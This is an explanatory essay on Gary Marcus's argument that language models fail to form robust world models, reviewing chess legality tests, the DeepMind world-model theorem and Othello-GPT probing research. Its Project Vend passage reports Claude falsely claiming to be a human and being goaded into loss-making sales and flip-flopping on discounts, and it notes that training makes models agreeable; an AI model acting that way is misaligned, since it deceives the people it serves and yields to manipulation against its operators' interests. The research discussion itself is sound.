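# Gary Marcus's objection that generative AI fails to form robust models of the world

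## What does Marcus claim, and what does he mean by a world model?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, emeritus at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2025 he published *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, an essay in his newsletter. He argues that large language models fail to build and maintain internal models of the things they write about, and that this failure causes many of their mistakes, from illegal chess moves to invented book titles.

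A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable numbers. In its basic training, the network reads passages from an enormous quantity of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual token would have scored higher. Developers usually then train the network further on example answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that nobody designed next-token prediction to teach a network how the world changes, but that the training text is full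 of events and their consequences, so a network may pick up some of that structure anyway. The dispute is about whether networks learn this structure, and how well.

### Ants, databases and chess boards

Marcus defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" and ideally up-to-date internal representation of some set of entities in some part of the world. It can be incomplete and occasionally wrong, but it has to be trustworthy.

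One of Marcus's examples of a world model comes from the psychologist Randy Gallistel. A wandering ant navigates by dead reckoning, updating an estimate of its position as it moves, so it can walk straight home. A database of people can also be updated, and a clerk who changes someone's telephone number can expect the new number to be there tomorrow. A video game's physics engine keeps track of objects' positions, properties and motions. A chess program stores which piece is on which square and updates that record after each move. It also keeps the earlier positions to detect draws by threefold repetition. Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s kept such a record of the board, and so does Stockfish, the leading engine today.

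Marcus says that people build world models too. Someone reading a children's story about a boy, a wallet and a Mr Thompson forms a mental record of who these people are and what has happened to them, and updates it while reading. He says nobody can point to where a language model stores all its information about Mr Thompson, or to the procedure that updates it. Ordinary software has both an identifiable store of information and a procedure for updating it. Marcus cites the title of computer scientist Niklaus Wirth's book *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*, and treats world models as central to the data structures.

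### The argument and its three claims

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To deal reliably with a changing situation, an animal, person or program needs a world model of it.
2. The builders of language models put no such model in. They hoped that one would emerge from statistics over huge amounts of data.
3. None has emerged, or none good enough.
4. Without one, a language model falls back on which words tend to go with which. That works where the training text is dense, as in the standard openings of chess, and breaks down elsewhere.

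Marcus concludes that many seemingly unrelated errors have a common cause, and that a bigger model of the same kind will keep making them. The premise about breakdown is the oldest part of his case. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, another essay from June 2025, he traces it to his 1998 work, which found that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it.

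The words "or none good enough" cause most of the difficulty. The June essay makes three different claims about what is missing, and its wording shifts between them.

| Claim | Marcus's wording | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit model is built in | "you cannot point to explicit data structures, such as databases, inside LLMs" | The design of the system |
| No model is learned | "they never induce proper worlds of anything" | A search inside the trained network |
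| No learned model is robust | "The lack of stable, robust world models matters enormously" | Behaviour in long or unfamiliar situations |

Hardly anyone disputes that developers leave explicit world models out, but a system might still learn one during training. Nobody programs the rules of grammar into a language model, yet its sentences are grammatical. When Marcus says that nobody can point to Mr Thompson's file, he is partly describing what researchers have managed to find so far. He knows this, and grants that one group has made a solid case for a learned model of the board game Othello.

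Marcus moves between two claims because the word "proper" is ambiguous. If a proper world model means any world model at all, a single learned example refutes him. If it means one stable enough to rely on, then "never induce proper worlds" means only that the models are not robust, which is the claim in the title. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to support his practical conclusion that nobody should fully trust these systems. It is not enough to support the forecast that bigger models will keep failing, because a patchy world model might improve with training.

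Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which he and Belle describe in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* as the integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. His standard example is the chess program Stockfish, in which a neural network judges how good a position is, while conventional code keeps track of the board and generates the moves. Other prominent researchers reject this remedy. Scientific American quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way such networks learn, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, who thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part "is probably a mistake". LeCun still agrees with Marcus that AI needs world models.

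### The errors outside chess

Marcus's main example in the essay is chess, but he collects errors from many other areas to support a general conclusion. Several are hallucinations, plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, from May 2025, he examined a machine-written biography of his friend, the comedian Harry Shearer. It called Shearer British, although he was born and raised in Los Angeles, and got the name of his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* wrong. (Marcus blames Google's AI Overviews in May but refers to ChatGPT when he retells the story in June.) He compares the mechanism to filling in a form with blanks for nationality and profession. In his account, the model fills in "British" because that word often occurs near words for entertainers.

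The error shows that a system can fail to state a fact reliably even when the fact is all over the web and almost certainly in the training data. It doesn't show that the system holds no stable record of anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer another cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give a point for a right answer and no credit for admitting ignorance, so training for high scores teaches a model to guess. On that account, a model might guess even when it has a usable signal of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence for such signals in larger models, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matches their accuracy reasonably well.

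Guessing explains errors about obscure facts better than it explains the error about Shearer, since by Marcus's count thousands of pages discuss his origins. Inconsistent answers would be stronger evidence for Marcus. He writes that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American the next, which a persistent record should prevent, but he gives no results from repeated questioning to support this. He also mentions a summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* that credited real authors with non-existent books. As he says, checking a library catalogue would have caught those errors. The list shows that the system didn't consult a catalogue, but not what its network had learned about authors.

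The tic-tac-toe games bear more directly on state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of a changing situation. Marcus played against Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, using the letters y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok missed his completed row and played on. He then beat it twice more. These failures are embarrassing on a board of only nine squares, but they don't prove that Grok lost track of the board. A player can know where every mark is and still forget to check for a finished row or choose a bad move. Marcus also reports no games with the usual X and O. If Grok had played those well, the change of letters would explain its failures, and his charge of mimicry would be much stronger. He acknowledges that other models might do better at this game.

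Marcus also points to errors of anatomy and physics in generated images and video. A friend of his asked ChatGPT for an upside-down dog and got a puppy with five legs. In a generated video of a chess game, one player slides his opponent's pawn sideways across several squares. Marcus thinks nothing in the system checks the picture against a model of what is normal for a dog. He may well be right that this check is missing, but a system could have learned a good deal about dogs and still fail to render an unusual pose. Image and video generators also train on a different task from text prediction, so their errors are indirect evidence about language models.

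The shop is the most interesting case because it ran for weeks. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic later reported that the model lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let mischievous employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Marcus picks out an episode in which an employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. The model agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

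Of everything on Marcus's list, that reversal comes closest to his definition, because a decision failed to persist. But the model's training or its set-up could also have produced the reversal. Reinforcement learning from human ratings tends to make models agreeable, because raters prefer answers that agree with them, and an agreeable shopkeeper gives discounts to whoever asks. According to Willison, the model in *Project Vend* also had a tool for keeping notes, so it could store a lasting record outside the network. It either failed to write the decision down or failed to act on what it wrote. Adding a database to a language model does not help if the model ignores it, which is a problem for the simplest version of Marcus's remedy.

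### A definition without entities

In a note to the June essay, Marcus discusses a rival definition of a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term as reinforcement learning researchers do, to mean any sufficiently accurate approximation of the function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. Nothing in this predictive world model has to correspond to an object.

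They prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have one. The agent receives a goal: a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent, so $\delta$ measures how far it falls short. Then its choices alone fix an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in its environment, with an error of at most

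$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a true probability of 0.7 and an agent handles goals of depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. Longer goals reduce the error further.

The proof works by making the agent choose between bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. Over a hundred presses, the agent can aim for the door to open at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses the more likely one. As *k* rises from 0 to 100, the choice flips, and if the door opens 70 percent of the time, it flips near 70. An experimenter can therefore estimate the probability from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

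The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with at least two actions and probabilities that stay fixed over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since removed the two assumptions about the agent, although the estimate is somewhat worse for agents that randomise. Multi-step goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can pursue immediate outcomes perfectly even when its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities.

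The theorem shows that any agent competent at long and varied goals has a predictive world model. It does not show that a given language model has one, because whether a language model is that competent is a separate, empirical question. The theorem also partly supports Marcus, since it implies that an agent whose choices do not encode an accurate model of its surroundings cannot be generally competent in them. He says that the work "converges to a degree" with his argument.

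Marcus's reason for thinking such a function is not enough is more an intuition than an argument. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, will need something closer to a physics engine, with representations of particular entities and their properties. The intuition reflects a real difference. In the original theorem, the agent is given the state and only has to learn what follows from it. A language model that reads a list of chess moves is not given the board, so it has to work out the position and keep it current, which Marcus says it cannot do. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but they do not claim that the agent plans with it.

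Marcus concedes that "state" is elastic and, read broadly enough, might cover any sort of model. For Zhu, a world model is any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. It is hard to see how a useful language model could fail to qualify. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require more. The network must represent the state of the world internally and use that representation to produce its output, and the representation must not be a trivial by-product of the data or the task. They leave aside the effects of actions. Their standard is much closer to Marcus's chess board than the DeepMind function is, though it does not require the representation to be stable.

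### From "it makes errors" to "it has no model"

Marcus had made the same inference three years earlier. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander observed in *My Bet* that Marcus kept publishing lists of questions that OpenAI's GPT models got wrong, but newer versions kept getting most of them right. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that particular examples got fixed, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He offered to bet that he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could break GPT-4 within a day.

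In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected to lose it, and disputed the inference instead. He suggested that people have world models only in the sense that they have messy habits of thought which approximate one when things go well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right compared with GPT-3's 63 percent, and asked whether the child had a world model. He also cited dreamers, who accept absurd events, and the Uzbek peasants whom the psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed in the Soviet Union. One peasant, told that bears are white where there is always snow and that a certain place always has snow, declined to say what colour its bears were because he had not been there. Alexander guessed, at close to even odds, that enough pattern-matching becomes world-modelling.

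In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that he had offered evidence, not proof. He denied that AGI should copy human weaknesses. People are bad at arithmetic, he argued, but nobody would accept a machine's bad arithmetic as a sign of general intelligence. He said Luria's interviews are a problem only for someone whose goal is to mimic people exactly. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 percent and the chance that it will need symbols at 80 percent. Alexander's estimates were 60 and 34 percent.

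This is a fair answer about what people should want from a machine, but it doesn't justify the inference. If a child who gets a quarter of the questions wrong still has a model of the world, then wrong answers alone cannot show that GPT-3 had none. They show that whatever it had was unreliable, which is the claim in the title of the 2025 essay. Marcus has a better reply in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, where he says that people often fail because their memory is limited, which should not be a problem for a computer with gigabytes of it. The kind of error then matters more than the number, because an error that poor memory cannot explain is better evidence of what is missing. His best example is from chess, where ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then made that jump in a game.

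Marcus and Alexander disagreed again in 2025. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported the end of a three-year bet with a reader over five intricate picture prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. The best image model of June 2022 got none right, and GPT-4o got all five right in June 2025. Marcus accepted the result in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that it showed any general mastery, since old public prompts may end up in the training data. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on his new prompt, which asked for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He also cautioned, drawing on cognitive psychology, that different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so a single output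 rarely reveals which one is at work. The same caution applies to failures, which weakens any argument from a list of striking mistakes, including his own.

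## Do illegal chess moves show that a model has no internal board?

Marcus begins his chess argument with the opening, which a language model can get through without any record of the board. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, many web pages give 3. Bb5, the Ruy Lopez, as a standard continuation, so a model can produce it from statistics alone. White's first move can lead to only 20 positions, but by the middlegame there are billions, hardly any of which appear in stored games. Marcus argues that copying then stops working, and that models play worse and start to make illegal moves. Yet the same models can recite the rules they break. He concludes that they never form a proper model "of the board and the rules".

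Marcus's evidence comes largely from Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France. For an earlier blog post, *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher had run hundreds of games between versions of GPT and chess engines. In June 2025, at Marcus's request, he tried OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. He found the play poor and got o3 to make an illegal move after four moves in one attempt and six in another. The middlegame usually starts later than that, although an opponent who plays oddly can leave the known openings within a few moves. Two months later, Marcus reported in *gpt 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that Acher had found GPT-5 still struggling with the rules.

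Language models seemed to do less badly at an exhibition tournament on the Kaggle platform that summer. Most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, according to The Spectator's *LLM chess*, though its columnist still called the play "woeful". Almost every game began with the Sicilian Defence, which fits Marcus's point about copied openings.

### The pinned pawn

In one of Acher's examples, o3, playing White, tried the move exd7+. The notation means that a pawn on the e-file captures on d7, where Black had a knight, and gives check. The move was illegal because the pawn was pinned, meaning that it was the only piece on the line between Black's queen and White's king. Moving it would have left White's king in check, which the rules forbid.

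Marcus takes the move as a sign that o3 had no model of the board, but much of the move matched the position. White had a pawn that attacked d7, Black had a knight there, and from d7 the pawn would have attacked Black's king. Perhaps o3 wrote exd7+ because the same characters appear in many game records. It is at least as likely that it had a roughly correct model of that part of the board.

If so, o3 may have lost track of the queen or its own king. Or it may have tracked every piece correctly but failed to check for the pin, as human beginners sometimes do. It may also have chosen a legal move and written down a different one. Only losing track of the pieces is clearly a missing world model as Marcus defines it, though his phrase "and the rules" could also cover failing to check for the pin.

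A tester cannot tell from one illegal move which fault produced it, but can learn more by giving the model some help and seeing whether the errors stop.

| Fault | Does supplying the position cure it? | Does supplying a list of legal moves cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost board | Yes | Yes |
| Misapplied rule | No | Yes |
| Garbled answer | No | No |

### Small error rates spoil many games

The frequency of illegal moves matters too. If each move is legal with probability $p$, independently of the others, a player gets through $n$ moves without an illegal one with probability $p^n$. For a game of 40 moves,

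$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.998^{40} \approx 0.92.$$

A model that moves legally 99 times out of 100 can still make an illegal move in a third of its games. Real errors probably cluster in unusual positions, in which case the same error rate would affect fewer games. Either way, a model could regularly make illegal moves even if it nearly always has the position right. Such a model would still lack the trustworthy record that Marcus asks for, whereas an ordinary chess program makes no illegal moves.

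*ChessBench* (2026), a benchmark apparently run by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield, measures legality with a coherence score, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.915, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764 and o3 scored 0.716. If games last 40 moves and errors are independent, GPT-5.4's score implies about one illegal move in 460, and o3's about one in 120.

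These figures come from a summary that Claude wrote for a blogger. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) recounts that Claude at first resisted the blogger's view of language models and chess, then accepted it after several rounds of argument. The scores are simple enough to accept as reported, but the summary's conclusion that the models lack an internal board is hardly independent.

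The summary's main evidence is an experiment in which a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8 percent of the time unaided and 73 percent of the time when the prompt listed the legal moves. This fits Marcus's diagnosis, but it fits a failure to apply the rules equally well, because a model that tracked the board perfectly but handled pins and blocked lines poorly would also improve when given the list. The list also gives away part of the position, since every move on it names the square where a piece now stands. The summary later includes the caveat that the experiment does not separate a lost board from faulty legality checking. A third condition that supplied the position but no list would help separate them. If the rate of legal moves rose nearly as far as it did with the list, the lost board would be the main problem.

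The 27 percent of moves that stayed illegal are harder for Marcus to explain. A model can copy a move from a list without tracking the board or knowing the rules, so those errors must be garbled answers or failures to use the prompt. Some of the original 92 percent probably were too. The starting figure of 8 percent is so far below the other models' scores that an old version or an unhelpful prompt may partly explain it.

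### When the model can see the board

Several tests supply the position so that the model doesn't have to remember it. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) starts a new conversation for every move and gives the model no history of the game. The model can ask for a diagram of the board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move. It forfeits the game if it gives three invalid replies in a row or uses up ten exchanges without moving. Its opponent picks legal moves at random.

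Across 30 games each, the 29 models without special training in reasoning won 0.7 percent on average and forfeited 71.9 percent. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4 percent and forfeited 24.4 percent. The models could request both the board and the legal moves, so very few of those forfeits can be due to unavoidably losing track of the board. Most are failures to follow a simple procedure. Like the shopkeeper with its notes, the models did not always make good use of an accurate record they could consult.

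Models improved quickly, though. In early results on the project's web page, Saplin had found no language model that could win a game against the random player, while a random player with White beats another random player about a tenth of the time. By the end of 2025, o3 on its medium setting had won all 30 of its games. Against a real engine, o3 on its low setting reached an Elo of only 758. Elo is a rating of playing strength computed from game results, comparable only within one pool of players. A rating of 758 indicates weak play, but a weak player can still know where the pieces are.

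*Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, gives a model the whole position in a one-line text code called FEN, and the model must find the single best move. Epoch AI generated the 100 positions by starting games with six random moves on each side, so a model cannot have copied the answers from stored games. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model scored below 40 percent. Five human players, most of them strong club players or better, scored between 40 and 75 percent on samples that were slightly harder than the full set. The puzzles test analysis, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether a model could have followed the game to that point. An outside audit also found that several Claude configurations often failed puzzles because they ran out of their token allowance before submitting a move, and Epoch AI changed the procedure in October 2026.

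Also in October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen published ratings for full games in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They gave each model the current position and the earlier ones, set it to a high level of reasoning, and had it play 32 games against eight engines. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. *ChessBench* had rated a preview version of the same Gemini model at 1149. The two Gemini ratings come from different pools, so they can't be compared exactly, but a player who lost track of the board by the middlegame could not hold a rating of 2200. In a smaller trial, described in *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both the position and the list of earlier moves. GPT-5.5 won the first game in 39 moves and lost the second by running out of tokens.

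In these tests, ordinary software keeps track of the board and gives it to the model. Marcus could reply that the software is doing the job he says language models cannot do. The results undercut his claim that models only mimic stored games, but they don't show that a model can maintain its own internal board.

### Playing from the moves alone

Testing for an internal board requires giving the model only the list of moves. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 real games, cut them off after between 5 and 50 moves, and asked GPT-4o to write down the resulting position. They scored each answer by the moves it allowed rather than by the number of correct squares, because an otherwise correct board with one king missing has 63 of its 64 squares right but can't occur in a legal game. They played sequences of four random legal moves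 from GPT-4o's position, and the score is the share of those sequences that were also legal from the true position.

After 5 moves the average score was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.001 for random boards. The average fell to about 0.015 in the longest games. If the same share $p$ of moves carries over at each step, the score is $p^4$, so the share fell from roughly 88 percent to 35 percent. This is the best evidence for Marcus in the chess literature, because the test examines the board itself and the model's record of it gets worse as the game goes on, as he predicts.

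Harang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's next move was still legal nearly all the time. Either the model had a better record of the board than it could write out, which they accept as a possibility, or a rough record is usually enough to produce a legal move. Recapturing a piece, for example, takes little more than knowing where it has just landed. But a rough record would be likely to miss a pin. They add that the results depend heavily on how the question is asked, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

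An older model also shows how much can depend on the prompt. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* was originally about ChatGPT's reputation for illegal moves. According to a correction at the top of the post, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct consistently plays legal moves, at an Elo of about 1800 to 2000, when the prompt is right. A model from 2023 could evidently play entire games, middlegames included, while the better-known ChatGPT made illegal moves. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token training never produces a usable board, and researchers have since read board positions directly from inside networks trained on chess games.

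Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, examined the separate question of whether a learned board stays accurate in unfamiliar play. They trained small networks on 10 million human games to give the exact state after every move. The state has 75 parts, 64 for the squares and 11 for details such as castling rights, and an answer counts as wrong if any part is wrong. They then tested the networks on new human games and on games of random legal moves. The rules are the same in both, but random play soon produces positions that no human game would reach.

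On human games, accuracy had largely levelled off once the networks had 18 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a chatbot has. On random games cut to the same lengths, clear differences between designs remained even at 43 million. A test on ordinary games can therefore make a network's board look more reliable than it is, which supports Marcus's claim about robustness. Design mattered most in the smallest networks, where the Transformer, the design behind most language models, did much worse than recurrent networks. A Transformer goes back over the earlier moves each time it works out the position, while a recurrent network keeps a running summary and updates it after each move, much as Marcus's definition requires. But Walker and Lyons gave their networks the correct board after every move during training, so their results show what such networks can learn when taught the board and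 leave open what a language model learns from text.

### Queen and the case for hybrids

Bhaskar and colleagues published their ratings when they introduced Queen, a model that looks at first like the hybrid Marcus has asked for. Queen joins SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network takes in the position square by square, and extra connecting layers let the language model use Leela's internal numbers as it writes. Queen picks a move and explains it in English.

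The team first trained the connecting layers on questions about the board, including boards several moves ahead. Then, in each of seven rounds, Queen explained the positions after its own candidate moves, a second language model merged these explanations into one, and the team trained Queen on the merged versions that passed a check by Stockfish. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, far above GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, though it is about a thousandth of their size. Leela's network on its own rates 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). The language model therefore makes the chess worse but contributes the explanation.

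To measure Leela's contribution, the team replaced it with a plain text list of every piece and its square. At the first stage of training, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, which is the rating for losing all 32 games. The language model could make almost no use of a complete and accurate board in the prompt. The rating was also 514 when the team kept Leela but skipped the training on board questions, so the language model had to learn to read a good internal representation before it could use it. These results come from one small model after brief training and don't apply to all language models, since GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 2071 from a board in text form.

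Queen supports the general idea that a language model benefits from a specialist partner, but it is much weaker support for symbols. Both halves are neural networks, and Leela learned its chess in training. The conventional code in Stockfish helped select the training examples, but a hand-written record of the board did not help the language model in the one experiment that tried it.

The board questions also come closest of all the tests to distinguishing losing track of the board from misapplying a rule. Given a position and up to eight further moves, the trained model identified the pieces' resulting locations with 99.97 percent accuracy. It answered questions about legal moves, captures and checks in such positions with 96.07 percent accuracy. Some of the gap may arise because the rule questions need longer answers. Still, the model made far more errors in applying the rules than in tracking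 the pieces, and the pinned-pawn error could also be a misapplied rule.

Queen still made things up, even with a strong chess partner. Its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess ideas such as forks and pins, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring and may have been biased towards its own explanations, but it also scored Gemini above Queen, at 3.30.

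## What did researchers find inside Othello-GPT, and does it answer Marcus?

Chess moves give only indirect evidence of what a model has learned. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Marcus thinks mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks work internally, has had "very limited success" in finding world models. The only solid case he had seen was Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the board game Othello.

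Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips every trapped disc. Discs can change hands several times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are full, but someone has to work through the flips to find out who owns them.

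### A network that never saw a board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT on 20 million games made of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, or told it that B4 is next to C4.

On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, but the copy's predictions on new games were still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

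The team then looked for the board with probes, small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Each probe takes the 512 activations $x$ at one layer and estimates whether a particular square is black, white or empty. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $W$ holds 512 weights for each of the three answers. The probe computes a weighted sum for each answer, and the softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

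Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, hardly better than the roughly 27 percent they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer. But results from a more powerful probe are harder to trust, because the probe might compute the board from traces of the moves instead of finding it already represented in the network. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises this caution about the experiment. The untrained network partly addresses it, since the same nonlinear probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong there.

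### Editing the board

A better check is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Li and colleagues took a half-played game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there, without changing the list of moves. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should now fit the edited board.

The network's predictions changed to match the edited boards closely. For a board with $N$ legal moves, the team took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Across 1,000 edits, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited boards before the intervention and 0.12 after it. Each illegal move in the top $N$ also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network made about one wrong prediction in every 17 positions after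 the intervention.

Another 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game could reach. For these, the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain with memorised statistics about which moves tend to follow which, because no training game could have contained those boards.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of linear probes was still puzzling. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if the network stored the board only in a nonlinear form, a sceptic could say that it had no explicit representation of the board at all. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found that the probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, while the network records whether it belongs to the player about to move.

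Suppose a white disc sits on E6 for two turns, and some quantity inside the network is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| Player to move | Colour of the disc on E6 | Owner, seen by that player | Quantity in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |

The quantity has switched sign even though the disc has not changed. A linear probe for "white" must give the quantity one fixed weight, so a weight that gives the right answer on White's turn gives the wrong one on Black's. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the quantity with whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine" can use the quantity directly, without taking the turn into account.

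The network's labels also suit its task. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own. This rule is the same for black and white, so the same calculation works for both players.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used linear probes with the new labels to read the state of board squares with up to 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent using the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported 99.5 percent.

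Editing the board became simpler too. Li and colleagues had needed repeated small adjustments, guided by the nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues just added a vector at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction that the probe associates with, for example, "mine" on E6, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The edit cut the average error from 2.72 to 0.10 when the researchers changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Because such a simple edit works, the probe is probably detecting a board state that the model represents, not computing one itself.

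### Does a bag of heuristics count?

These experiments show that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it computes the board's state. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found many small rules tied to particular squares. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just taken A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes misfires, with later layers correcting the result. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Lin and colleagues called their report interim and could not rule out that the network also learned a single compact procedure.

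The network's design may leave few alternatives to a bag of heuristics. In a Transformer, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. By the time the network has worked out the board after move 20, the result is in its middle layers, so the lower layers can't use it when they process move 21. A Transformer therefore has to go back over the earlier moves each time. One commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues thought that heuristics might be close to the best this design can do.

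Whether that is a world model depends on whether the definition concerns the record or how the network produces it. Othello-GPT clearly meets the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025, which concerns the record and its use. Marcus's definition is harder to apply. The network represents a set of entities, the squares, and the representation is nearly always up to date, but the representation doesn't persist as Stockfish's board does. This seems a weak reason to disqualify it, since a bank that added up every past transaction whenever a customer asked for a balance would still have the right balance.

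Heuristics matter more to the claim about robustness. A program that applies the flipping rule gets every board right, while a collection of local rules can fail on a combination that was rare in training. At 99.6 percent accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be right only about 77 percent of the time if errors were independent ($0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$). The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster and some may come from the probe rather than the model. Li and colleagues also found that moderately powerful probes were less accurate on a square just after it changed or when it had stayed the same for a long time. They interpret this as delayed updating followed by forgetting, which is much like the instability Marcus describes.

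The network doesn't rely only on its internal board to predict legal moves either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut may be enough when few empty squares remain. Yet edits to the internal board still controlled the predictions in these late positions, with an average error of 0.11.

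The Othello result also holds for models other than the small GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar representations of the board. They conclude that all seven learned the board's layout as well as how to play.

### A more complicated game

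In June 2025 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had systematically derived a world model anywhere else, "not in more complicated games". Karvonen (2024) had already done so for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, after training two small GPTs on 16 million human games as plain text, one character at a time. The larger model had 50 million parameters.

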